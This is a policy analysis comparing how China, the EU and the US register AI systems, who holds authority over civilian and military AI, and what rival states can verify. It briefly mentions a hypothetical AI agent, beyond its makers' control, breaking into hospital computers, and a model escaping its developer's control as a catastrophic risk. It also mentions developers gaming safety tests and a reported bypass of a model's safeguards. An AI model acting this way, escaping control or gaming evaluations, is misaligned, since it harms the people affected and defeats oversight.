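China still has no general AI law. Its filing system is based on separate rules for recommendation algorithms, deep synthesis and generative AI, which ministries can revise more easily than a national law. In July 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, the country's economic planning agency, called for faster work on an AI law, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's *AI Monthly* (2026). When a draft appears, a rival should probably check its scope first. A law that kept the public-opinion trigger would add little to what the lists already show, but a rival could learn much more if the law covered powerful models before their release or required the regulator to publish its refusals.

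### What a rival can conclude from the filings

A rival can be confident that the rules exist, because the texts are public and thousands of companies have gone through the procedures. But it could misjudge the rules if it read only the texts, because Articles 17, 24 and 27 do not mention test accounts or repeated rounds of testing. One lawyer told Bit Wise that practice had started first and formal law might follow.

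The CAC can enforce the rules, though its formal penalties are modest. A company that fails to file an algorithm first faces a warning or an order to correct the failure. If it does not comply, or the case is serious, the authorities can suspend updates to its service and fine it between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan, according to a translation of the 2022 rules on Digital Policy Alert. The maximum fine is about $14,000, a negligible sum for Baidu or Apple. Keeping a product off the Chinese market for months would cost such a company far more.

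Most evidence that the CAC uses its powers comes from outside the filings. In July 2023, two weeks before the generative AI measures took effect, a leading app store removed nearly 100 apps that offered ChatGPT-related services. *A Preliminary Analysis of Algorithm Filing and Security Assessment Requirements for Generative AI Services* (Xie and Zhao, 2023) quotes the store's explanation that the apps lacked the licences they needed to operate in China. A foreign government could have observed these removals, which show that Chinese rules had an effect. But they don't show that the CAC's filing rule did, because the only licence the store named is issued by the industry ministry.

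Merits & Tree also reports that the first phase of a CAC campaign against misuse of AI had dealt with more than 14,000 offending products by July 2026, several times the number of filed and registered services combined. This suggests that the regulator is active, and perhaps that many products had been operating outside the rules. The figure alone doesn't show how many lacked a filing and how many had broken some other rule, such as a ban on certain content.

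The government publishes only successful filings. One lawyer told Bit Wise that a company can't really fail, because it changes the model and tries again. From abroad, a model that has been stuck in testing for a year looks the same as one that nobody has submitted. A rival state therefore can't calculate a rejection rate, which would be one of the simplest signs of how strict the CAC is.

The public entries don't help readers judge what a particular model will do. The regulator holds more relevant material, including the company's self-assessment, test questions and lists of blocked keywords, so China could disclose more without collecting anything new. It might not want to, because the keyword lists would reveal what the government censors, and developers might use the test questions to pass without making their models any safer.

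The filings also can't show that no models are missing, since many have no reason to be on the lists. The news outlet 36kr estimated in May 2024 that China had 305 models, of which about 45% had completed filing. Some of the rest may have been waiting for a result, but academic research institutions had built 60 of the 305 and may never have meant to put them online. Companies can also launch abroad while they wait for a result in China, or sell only to other businesses, although the CAC reportedly asks companies to file some of those products too.

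The largest gap for a rival state is probably the models that developers keep for their own use. A Chinese AI company could use its most capable model internally to write code or train its successor, and the filing rules would not apply to that model as long as the public had no access to it. The rules also don't apply to military models.

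## Reading the EU database and United States filings

The EU requires companies to register AI systems based on what the systems are for, whereas China requires companies to file when their services reach the public. Annex III of the EU's AI Act lists uses that count as high-risk, such as ranking job applicants, grading students and examining asylum claims. Companies that sell AI for those uses must enter it in a database run by the European Commission, the EU's executive. A chatbot for planning holidays doesn't need an entry, however capable its underlying model.

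The European Commission's *Article 49* gives the amended text of this duty, which falls on three groups:

- Providers, meaning companies that develop a high-risk system or sell one under their own name, must register themselves and the system before it goes on the market or into use.
- Providers that consider a system in one of the listed areas harmless enough to escape the high-risk rules must register it too.
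- Public authorities must register their use of a high-risk system.

Private users don't have to register their use of AI systems, according to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* about the database. For example, a bank that buys software for ranking applicants doesn't have to register its use, but a city council that buys the same software does.

The duty also covers some systems that never leave the company that built them. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, includes the definition of putting a system into service, which covers supply for a company's own use. A bank that writes its own program to rank applicants would therefore have to register it. China's filing rules would probably not cover such a program, because the public never uses it. Annex III of the EU law does not list writing software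 or training new models, so an AI developer could use its most capable model for both without registering anything.

### What an entry contains

Suppose a Dutch company sells software that ranks job applicants. The European Commission's *Annex VIII* requires the company to give its name and contact details, the product's name and purpose, and a short description of the data it uses and how it works. The company must also list the EU countries where it sells the product, state whether the product is still on the market, and attach the instructions for use and a declaration that the product conforms to the EU AI Act.

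The instructions may be the most useful part for a foreign analyst, because Article 13 of the act requires them to state how accurate the system is. An analyst could buy the Dutch software, run it on a set of applications and compare the results with the stated figure. China's public entries contain very little that anyone could test this way.

The entry's status field could also show how many registered products are still in use, which China's running totals do not. This depends on companies keeping their entries up to date, as the annex requires.

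No field records which general-purpose model a product is built on, how much computing power went into training it, or how it scored on safety tests. In China, public generative AI apps must at least display the name of the model they use.

A public authority's entry links to the provider's entry and summarises the authority's assessments of how the system affects fundamental rights and personal data. A foreign reader could use these entries to work out which agencies in a country rely on which suppliers. This should be easier than in China, where the regulator issues its lists as Word documents, because the European Commission's *Article 71* calls for public information that is easy to navigate and machine-readable.

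### What the public can't see

Only the Commission and certain national authorities can open the closed section for policing, migration, asylum and border control, and even they will find less there than the public finds in an ordinary entry. A company that sells software to a police force gives its own name, the product's name, purpose and status, and the countries where it is sold. The company leaves out how the software works, any certificate, the declaration of conformity and the instructions. The police force registers its use of the software but not its assessment of the effects on people's rights. *Annex II*, a copy of the list of registration fields from the European civil liberties monitor Statewatch, marks those that do not apply to these systems.

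If EU governments ever agreed to show a rival the closed section, it would learn little more than who supplies what to whom.

AI that keeps power grids, water supplies or road traffic safe does not go into the EU database. Companies register it with national authorities, and Article 49 doesn't require those authorities to publish anything. A foreign analyst might have to search in 27 countries and might find nothing in most of them. The public also can't see entries for systems that companies are testing in real-world conditions, unless the company agrees.

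Article 2(3) of the act exempts uses that are exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether an army, a private contractor or anyone else does the work.

A company might sell face-recognition software to an army, a border force and, where national law allows, a football stadium. The army's version would need no entry in the EU database, the border force's would be in the closed section, and only the stadium's would be public. A rival state that found the public entry would know that the company's software could pick out faces in a crowd, but would have to guess who else had bought it.

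The act also leaves out systems built solely for scientific research, as well as research and development before a product reaches the market. A rival therefore can't use the database to follow what European laboratories are working on.

### Systems that companies exempt themselves

Under Article 6(3), a company can decide that a system used in an area on the Annex III list is not high-risk if the system meets certain conditions, such as performing only a narrow procedural task. The Dutch company might sell a simpler program that checks whether applicants have attached all their documents, and conclude that it is not high-risk.

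The Commission proposed ending companies' duty to register such systems. Industry largely welcomed the idea, but civil society groups and some legislators feared a loophole, according to IAPP's *A view from Brussels*. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, kept the duty, the law firm Pinsent Masons reported.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, shortened the entry by deleting points 7 and 9 of Annex VIII, section B. These points had required companies to summarize their grounds for considering a system not high-risk (point 7) and to list the EU countries where they had marketed it (point 9). The Future of Life Institute's *Annex VIII* still displays the deleted wording.

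The company must still name the condition it relies on. A foreign reader will therefore be able to count the publicly registered systems that companies have exempted and see that one of them supposedly performs a "narrow procedural task", but won't be able to see why the company thinks so. This loss matters because companies have a strong incentive to stretch the exemption, and a dishonest company can name the same condition as an honest one.

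The company must still document its assessment and the reasons for it before it launches the system, and national authorities can ask to see the documentation.

### A duty to register, but no database

The Digital Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply. It postponed the rules for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027 and those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, to 2 August 2028. The reasons given in the regulation are late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities. Only the Annex III systems go into the EU database, so the December 2027 date matters more to anyone who plans to use it.

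But lawmakers postponed only Sections 1, 2 and 3 of the act's chapter on high-risk AI. The duty to register is in Article 49, which is in Section 5, so it seems to have begun on 2 August 2026, 16 months before companies have to meet the standards that their entries are supposed to describe. Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including business registration requirement for Annex III high-risk AI systems* lists the duty as one that "formally remains applicable" from that day. The related duty to document an exemption starts only in December 2027, according to Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including business registration documentation requirement*.

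Companies have nowhere to register yet. Henning (2026), in *Civil society warns EU AI Act delays weaken critical safeguards*, reports that the Commission appears to have put off the EU database until the second half of 2027. He also notes that companies may still have had to register by August 2026, because the article was not changed.

A company could reasonably argue the opposite, because the rules that define a high-risk system are in Section 1, which the Digital Omnibus did postpone. On that reading, no system is legally high-risk until December 2027, so there is nothing to register. A court might have to settle the question, though the Commission is unlikely to punish companies for not registering in a database that it hasn't opened.

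The database will probably be incomplete even after it opens. The high-risk rules will apply to a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the new date. Selling a single unit before that date is enough to exempt later units of the same model. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by 2 August 2030.

Tech Policy Press' *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* quotes Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, who warned that the delay gives companies a reason to launch their riskiest systems early. If a foreign analyst in 2029 found a well-known hiring program missing from the database, they couldn't tell whether its maker had broken the law or had launched it early enough to be exempt.

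### Who checks the entries

Providers write their own entries. An outside body has to certify some systems that use biometric data, such as faces or fingerprints, but most other entries will rest on the provider's own declaration that it complies.

A declaration also means less if nobody has settled what compliance involves. The EU's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for the technical standards behind the high-risk rules. By October 2026 they had published one of them, on quality management, according to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the European Parliament's research service keeps up to date. A hiring program's declaration would be much easier to check if it referred to a published test of accuracy.

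Regulators can investigate entries afterwards. The Digital Omnibus gave new powers to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises the most capable models. The office now has sole responsibility for most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and for AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities supervise most of the rest. Several countries had not yet appointed theirs when the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reviewed their progress.

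The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the text that sets out the AI Office's powers. AI Office officials can enter a company's premises, examine and copy its records, question its staff and seal rooms during an inspection. They can call on the police if the company obstructs them, and need a judge's permission where national law requires it. The office can also inspect remotely and order a company to give it access to an AI system and explain how the system works.

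The power of entry covers only premises "located in the Union". If a developer trains its models in California and has a sales office in Dublin, officials can search the Dublin office but not the California site. For the California site, they would have to rely on what the company sent them and on remote access to its systems.

This limit affects a large part of the market, because the act applies to companies that sell in the EU wherever they are based. American and Chinese companies that sell there will have to register their high-risk systems too. An analyst who counted entries to measure Europe's AI industry would also count imported systems.

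The AI Office can fine companies that mislead it. It can ask for information by "simple request", which a company may ignore, but any answer must be correct and not misleading. It can also demand information by formal decision, and can then also fine the company for an incomplete answer. Under Article 99(5) of the act, the fine can reach €7.5 million or 1% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €36.5 billion, that would be €365 million. If the same company refused to answer a formal demand, the office could also impose penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover, which would be €5 million a day.

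These sums are far larger than China's maximum fine of about $14,000 for failing to file an algorithm, and they give companies a good reason not to lie to the Commission. They would not stop the Commission itself from misleading a foreign government, although it would have to expect European companies, courts and journalists to notice.

The AI Office must publish its decisions on violations, with the company's name and any penalty, and its decisions that make a company's promises binding. A rival could use these decisions to see whether the office enforces its rules, which it can't easily do for the Chinese regulator because that regulator doesn't publish its refusals. But the office may use what it collects in these investigations only for the purposes of the act, so the EU would probably need a new legal basis to give Beijing or Washington an inspection report as part of an exchange.

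A different part of the act covers the AI models that worry rivals most. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A rival interested in frontier models should read that list before the database of high-risk uses.

The Commission has reportedly asked two developers of such models, OpenAI and Anthropic, how many safety incidents they have had, where these affected the EU and what the companies have changed in response (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). In an open letter that the newsletter also covers, several campaign groups, researchers and members of the European Parliament point out that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims, for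 example on computing power and test results. If European officials can't yet do this for companies within their jurisdiction, a foreign government reading the same declarations is even less able to.

### What American developers publish and what officials keep

The United States has no national register that AI developers must join. Federal agencies publish inventories of their own uses of AI, but developers file mainly under state laws.

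California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Most of its duties fall on developers whose annual revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeds $500 million. The law covers models based on the computing power used to train them, however customers use them, which makes it more useful to a rival state than the EU's list of uses. But computing power is a rough guide to what a model can do. Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less of it, so a powerful American model may fall below the computing threshold.

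Large developers must publish a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Examples include a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a report that summarises its risk assessments and outside evaluators' role in them.

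Developers may black out passages to protect trade secrets, public safety or national security. They must then describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. A foreign reader can at least see that something is missing, which is impossible with a Chinese entry or a closed EU one.

California's Office of Emergency Services receives reports that the public does not. Developers must report critical safety incidents to it within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Large developers must also send the office summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. These reports are exempt from public-records requests. From 2027, the office is to publish only anonymised annual summaries of incidents.

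California's officials receive information about unreleased models, which China's filings and the EU database largely leave out. But a rival state would learn almost nothing about these models from the published documents. It might learn more from employees, whom California law protects if they report serious dangers.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers reports in *New York RAISE Act* (2026) that the state has opened registration for large frontier developers. Companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, whereas California normally allows 15 days. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation, which is also California's maximum for each violation, including for materially false statements about catastrophic risk. A fine of that size would matter little to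 a company with billions in revenue, but the publicity might matter to it.

Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, goes further by requiring annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. It is the first state law to do so, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor could check whether a developer's staff follow its published framework, which nobody can judge from the framework alone. The audits' value to a foreign government would depend on how much of the findings it can read and whether it trusts an auditor working under American law.

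These states' laws barely address the armed forces. California's definition of catastrophic risk expressly excludes lawful activity by the federal government. A developer could publish a thorough account of how it keeps terrorists from misusing its model without mentioning how the Pentagon uses the same model.

The federal government's main contribution is a June 2026 executive order that set up a voluntary review of AI models. The review lasts up to 30 days and uses classified benchmarks, which are tests whose contents the government keeps secret.

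Keeping the tests secret makes it harder for attackers to learn from the questions and for developers to game the tests. But a rival state that heard a model had passed would not know what the reviewers had asked or what score counted as a pass. Washington has much the same problem with China's unpublished chatbot tests.

The rival would also learn little from knowing that a model had not gone through the review. The review is voluntary, so a developer might skip it to save a month, keep its technology away from officials or hide a dangerous result. Washington could tell outsiders more by publishing the name and version of each model it reviewed, even if it kept the questions and scores secret.

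### One company in three systems

A company might release a public chatbot built on its own frontier model, sell a version that ranks job applicants and supply a third version to an army. In China, the chatbot would go through official testing and appear on the public list. In the EU, only the hiring version would need an entry in the database. In California, the company would publish its safety framework and a report on the underlying model if it met the thresholds, but would not have to list the products built on that model. None of the three jurisdictions would require a public entry for the army's version.

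A rival state therefore can't judge which government is more open by comparing the number of entries. It could learn more by comparing one company's disclosures across all three systems and looking for contradictions, such as a risk that the company describes in California but leaves out of its European instructions.

| | China | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit registered | Algorithm or generative AI service | High-risk AI system; public authorities' use of one | Large frontier developer in New York; elsewhere, developers publish documents without a common register |
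| Trigger | Service could influence public opinion or mobilise people | Use on the Annex III list | In California, training above 10²⁶ operations; most duties also require revenue above $500 million |
| Public fields | Company, product and filing number; short description for algorithms | Provider, purpose, how the system works, status, countries, declaration of conformity and instructions; fewer for self-exempted systems | Safety frameworks; in California, also reports on new frontier models |
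| Checks behind them | Officials test public chatbots before launch | Mostly the provider's own declaration; certificates for some biometric systems; inspections on EU premises | Fines; annual audits in Illinois from 2028; voluntary federal review |
| Exclusions | Military models and those without public users | Military, defence and national security uses; research; policing and border entries closed to the public | In California, models below the computing threshold and risks from lawful federal activity |

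## Finding out who has authority over civilian and military AI

Suppose an AI agent from China began breaking into American hospitals' computers, and officials in Washington suspected its makers had lost control of it. They would want to reach someone in China who could shut it down. If the agent ran on a public chatbot service, the right agency to call would probably be China's internet regulator, the CAC, which can take such services offline. But if an army laboratory had built the agent, the CAC might not have the power to ask about it.

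To contact the right officials, Washington would have to know which Chinese bodies have the authority to approve, inspect or stop an AI system, and whom those bodies answer to. Authority also affects how much a promise is worth, because officials can commit only the bodies they control. If the EU's AI Office promised Beijing that European AI would never select human targets, that promise would not bind the French army.

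A rule may also fail to cover the systems a rival fears most. In its annual defence bill for 2026, the US Congress told the Pentagon to assess its major AI systems by January 2028, but a system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) point out in *The NDAA* that some of the most powerful systems may have far fewer users.

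### Laws, appointments, budgets and decisions

An outsider can start by looking at who issued the law. Seven Chinese bodies, including the CAC and the ministries for police, industry and science, jointly issued the 2023 measures on generative AI. Each has some claim to enforce them, although the CAC runs the filing system.

But authority can shift before the law changes. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reports that in mid-2026 the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, created a new manager for unmanned weapons by memo. On 30 September he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would put the armed forces' scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. Congress must authorise a new command of this kind, but *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) quotes a memo saying that Hegseth "can delegate available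 authorities as necessary" if Congress does not legislate.

A foreign analyst who waited for the law might therefore notice the command late. Appointments would give earlier warning. The project's head, Owen West, already reports directly to Hegseth, and the Pentagon plans to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027.

Budgets can show that a body lacks the means to do its job. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft law that would make the Pentagon's operational testing office responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work as expected in realistic conditions. The Pentagon had just proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds (Liang 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). Congress had also ordered the Pentagon to set up a committee of senior officials on advanced AI by April 2026, but gave it no staff or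 money of its own. Basumallik and colleagues found no public sign by the end of June that the committee existed. The law didn't require the Pentagon to announce the committee, so it may have been meeting anyway.

The best evidence that a body can stop an AI system is that it has done so. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign users, including its own foreign employees, from its models Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic said the government had given it only spoken evidence of the problem, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The order relied on export controls, which the Commerce Department lifted on 30 June, according to Merits & Tree's June digest. An analyst who had read only American AI laws would not have expected export controls to take a leading model offline, since no federal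 law requires American developers to get a licence before they launch a chatbot.

### China

The CAC is both a government regulator and the office of a Communist Party commission on cyberspace that Xi Jinping chairs, so it has more influence than an ordinary regulator. Its heads have usually also been deputy heads of the party's propaganda department, which may help explain why its chatbot tests put forbidden content first.

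Other bodies also have authority. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology regulates telecoms and promotes the AI industry, the Ministry of Science and Technology oversees research, and the National Development and Reform Commission handles economic planning. Merits & Tree lists nine Chinese developments in June 2026, none of which was an action by the CAC. For example, the industry ministry published a three-year plan for AI in telecoms, and the financial regulator issued 32 recommendations to banks and insurers.

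One month's news is a poor measure of the CAC's influence, which can also work through other institutions. New Shanghai Stock Exchange guidelines require developers of large AI models that list under a special route to have completed any mandatory filings. A delay at the CAC could therefore delay a company's fundraising.

Chinese officials also disagree in ways the law doesn't reveal. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society suggests watching how many of Nvidia's H200 chips China imports. Washington had approved sales by May 2026, but Beijing was holding them up. Chinese AI companies wanted the computing power, while security officials feared dependence on American technology. Lee expects deliveries to show which side is gaining influence. But deliveries would be ambiguous evidence, because she also says Beijing might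 allow them if it felt more confident in China's own chips.

The armed forces answer to the Central Military Commission, a party body that Xi also chairs. The defence ministry handles relations with foreign militaries but does not command troops, so foreign officials can use it to deliver a message but can't expect it to stop a weapon. The civilian regulators and the army share a superior only at the top of the party, so a promise covering both would need Xi's backing.

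### The European Union

The AI Office shares supervision of AI products with national authorities, which member states were supposed to name by 2 August 2025. Ireland, where many American technology companies have their European headquarters, was still preparing legislation in June 2026, when its government approved the publication of an AI regulation bill, according to Merits & Tree. In a country that has not named its authorities, a foreign government with a complaint about an AI product may find nobody with the power to act on it.

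The EU's founding treaty leaves national security to the member states. A rival worried about Polish military drones would have to deal with the Polish government, because an agreement with the EU on civilian AI would not cover the drones.

### The United States

No single American department is in charge of AI. Besides Commerce, a rival would have to watch the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects electronic intelligence and protects government networks. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) has the NSA help protect developers' models from theft and help write test methods for AI used in national security.

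The Treasury has also become important. In a 2026 interview quoted in Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, its secretary, Scott Bessent, said that American and Chinese officials would discuss a protocol to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. He is also due to chair a new US–China Board of Investment. Cory Combs of the consultancy Trivium China argues in the DigiChina forum that the board would give the Treasury more say over which technologies count as sensitive. Combs considers the Treasury somewhat more open to the economic benefits of Chinese investment than other key agencies, so Bessent's role as chair may matter to Beijing.

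U.S. states can sue or fine AI developers. Florida, for example, sued OpenAI in June 2026, alleging that it had misleadingly marketed ChatGPT as safe for teenagers. But U.S. states can't command the Pentagon or make a treaty with China.

Companies have even less power to commit the government. In early 2026 Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon responded with what Liang calls "unprecedented coercive actions". Hegseth had already ordered suppliers in January to accept "any lawful use" of their models. A Chinese official would have been wrong to treat Anthropic's rules as a limit on the American armed forces.

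| | China | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can take a commercial AI model off the market? | The CAC, for public services | The AI Office for general-purpose models; national authorities for most other products | No general licensing body; the government has used export controls |
| Who approves an autonomous weapon? | The military chain under the Central Military Commission; no published procedure | Each member state | Senior Pentagon officials |
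| Who could commit both civilian and military bodies? | Xi, who chairs both party commissions | No EU body | The president, within limits set by Congress and the courts |

### The Geneva talks of May 2024

The United States and China held their first government talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, and sent different kinds of officials. According to Geopolitechs, the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side, rather than the agencies that usually handle technical negotiations on AI. The Cyberspace Administration of China and the industry, science and planning bodies supported it. The White House's National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, which included senior officials specialising in AI safety and critical technologies.

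Geopolitechs infers that Beijing saw the talks mainly as a way to stabilise relations, much as it had used climate talks, while Washington wanted a specialised channel for managing risks. The Americans complained about misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese objected to American controls on chip exports. Neither side sent people who could settle the other's complaint. A diplomat from the North America department could not change how Chinese police use AI, and export controls were the job of the Commerce Department, which did not lead the American team.

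The talks produced no joint statement or project. The mismatch was probably not the main reason, since relations were tense and both governments may have wanted only a first meeting, but it limited what the delegates could promise. If the Americans had asked how China tests its chatbots, the CAC's officials might have known the answer, but they were there to support diplomats who had no authority over the tests. Geopolitics also narrowed the discussion. The account lists no military body on the Chinese side, so the delegation was poorly placed to discuss weapons.

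### The Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons

The US Department of Defense has published its procedure for approving autonomous weapons in *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action.

Three senior officials must approve most such weapons before formal development and again before the armed forces start using them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve both times. The third approval comes from the under secretary for research at the first stage and the under secretary for acquisition at the second. The deputy defence secretary can waive the review if there is an urgent military need.

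A rival would also have to read the exceptions:

- Cyber weapons, mines and unarmed vehicles are outside the directive.
- So are systems that are not weapons, which probably includes software that only suggests targets to an officer. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the whole "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to attacking it, as a weapon system.
- Some defensive weapons do not need the senior review, such as a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles under its crew's supervision.
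- Other agencies, such as the CIA, are not bound by the directive, because it applies only to the Defense Department, as Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* notes.

Semi-autonomous weapons are also exempt from the senior review. A weapon counts as semi-autonomous if the Pentagon does not intend it to operate autonomously in any mode. The same drone could therefore need two rounds of approval or none, depending on how the Pentagon intends to use it. A rival that captured the drone and took it apart might still not know which rules applied.

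The directive's central requirement is that people can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Liang notes that the phrase has never had a clear definition. The directive does not require a person to control the weapon throughout. Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, cited by Basumallik and colleagues, gives the example of a person who assesses the surroundings and decides to deploy a weapon that then operates by itself.

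An outsider could almost never tell if the Pentagon broke the directive. In DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), a spokesperson declined to discuss the review of "any particular weapon system". In June 2026, the department was still "largely unforthcoming" about how it applied the directive, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

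Congress receives more information. The Pentagon must notify Congress's defence committees within 30 days of any waiver, in an unclassified document that describes the weapon and gives the reason. It must also brief them on changes to the directive and report every year until the end of 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. A rival might learn of a waiver if a member of Congress mentioned it in public. But officials who skipped the review without a waiver might not tell Congress.

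Outsiders also cannot easily tell which version of the directive is in force. On 5 June 2026 President Trump gave the Pentagon until 3 September to update it. In a letter to Hegseth the following week, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would limit the risks if the new version sped up the use of such weapons or shortened their testing. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text is the latest that a foreign reader can consult, though the department may have adopted another without releasing it. Trump also ordered annual reviews, so even a current text could soon be out of date.

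### The June 2026 memorandum

Trump ordered the update in NSPM-11, which he signed three days after his executive order on voluntary reviews of AI models. The memorandum directs the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and to ensure that no company can disable or alter a system they depend on without the government's approval. It also requires the AI they use to be reliable and controllable, and makes commanders and agency heads accountable for protecting civil liberties.

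A rival could check very little of this. For example, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, but they can make exceptions for up to a year. They must report each exception to two of the president's advisers, but the White House text does not require them to tell Congress or the public. A foreign analyst might notice that a contract had ended, but if it continued, they couldn't tell whether the company had complied or the agency had made an exception. Trump also ordered a classified annex, which could change how agencies apply the public text.

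The memorandum directs American intelligence agencies to prioritise collecting and analysing information on foreign AI, including "AI governance and policies" that threaten the United States. American analysts therefore have orders to study other countries' authority structures, and will presumably have secret sources to compare with the published ones.

NSPM-11 also cancelled President Biden's 2024 memorandum on the same subject and its associated guidance. That guidance had barred agencies from using AI to remove humans from decisions about using nuclear weapons. The public text of NSPM-11 doesn't mention nuclear weapons. The ban may survive in the classified annex or in separate nuclear policy, but a Chinese reader can't tell from the memorandum.

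### The Biden–Xi statement on nuclear weapons

Biden and Xi met in Lima in November 2024 and affirmed "the need to maintain human control" over decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to a White House announcement that Geopolitechs quotes. Both men had authority over their countries' nuclear forces, unlike the officials in Geneva. But they did not sign a treaty, and Biden left office two months later.

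The statement leaves room for AI to influence a launch. If software mistook a flock of birds for incoming missiles and a president ordered a strike in response, a human would still have made the decision. Similarly, the Senate committee's 2026 draft would ban AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon but not from nuclear targeting, which a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would cover, according to Liang.

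No outsider could reliably tell whether either country broke this promise. The evidence would be in the software of nuclear command systems, which both countries guard closely, and a rival would probably need a spy or a defector to learn of it. The promise is still more believable than most promises that nobody can check, because each leader has his own strong reason not to let a machine start a nuclear war.

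### The Political Declaration and China's papers

In February 2023 the United States launched a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. China was not among the nearly 60 states that had endorsed it by the end of 2024. Those that endorsed it say they will review the legality of military AI, have senior officials oversee its most consequential uses, test it, and be able to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. The first version also called for human control over nuclear weapons, but the final version of November 2023 left this out.

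The declaration is not legally binding, and an outsider could rarely tell if a state ignored it. The easiest part to check is the promise to release "appropriate information" about how the state is carrying out the measures. A rival could see whether a state had published anything, but the state decides what is appropriate, and its army could publish a good testing policy without running the tests.

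China has set out its views mostly in papers for United Nations talks. In December 2021 it urged states, especially the major powers, to be cautious about military AI and to keep weapons under human control. In 2022 it proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it described by five features: they are lethal, operate without human control throughout their task, cannot be stopped once they start, kill indiscriminately and can learn to exceed what humans expect of them.

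States have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons (Congressional Research Service, 2026), so China can propose a category this narrow. If a weapon must have all five features to fall into the category, an off switch would make it acceptable. A rival that saw the weapon in a parade could not tell whether it had an off switch.

The papers describe what China wants states to agree on, so the Chinese army would not be breaking a rule if it built the kind of weapon condemned in them. China has published no known equivalent of Directive 3000.09. A Chinese analyst can learn from the directive which American officials are supposed to approve an autonomous weapon, though not whether they did. An American analyst can't tell from China's publications which officers would have to approve a Chinese one, or whether the army requires a special review at all.

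## How arms-control data exchanges make declarations checkable

In the 2010s, American officials could look up the serial number, type and home base of every long-range nuclear missile that Russia declared, and could send inspectors to check. Russian officials could do the same for American missiles. Their treaty, New START, limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers, whether deployed or not. It also set out what each government had to declare and how the other could check those declarations.

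### Agreeing what to count

The New START protocol defines 90 terms, according to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents* that the US government prepared for the Senate. For instance, a missile is "deployed" only while it is in or on its launcher. If a crew takes it out for maintenance, both the missile and the launcher become non-deployed and the totals change.

Inspectors count a missile's warheads by counting its re-entry vehicles, which protect warheads as they fall back through the atmosphere. Each re-entry vehicle counts as one warhead, even if it carries a conventional explosive. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains that a bomber also counts as one warhead, although it can carry 16 to 20 weapons. Neither side normally keeps nuclear weapons loaded on its bombers, so inspectors who counted what was on board would have found none.

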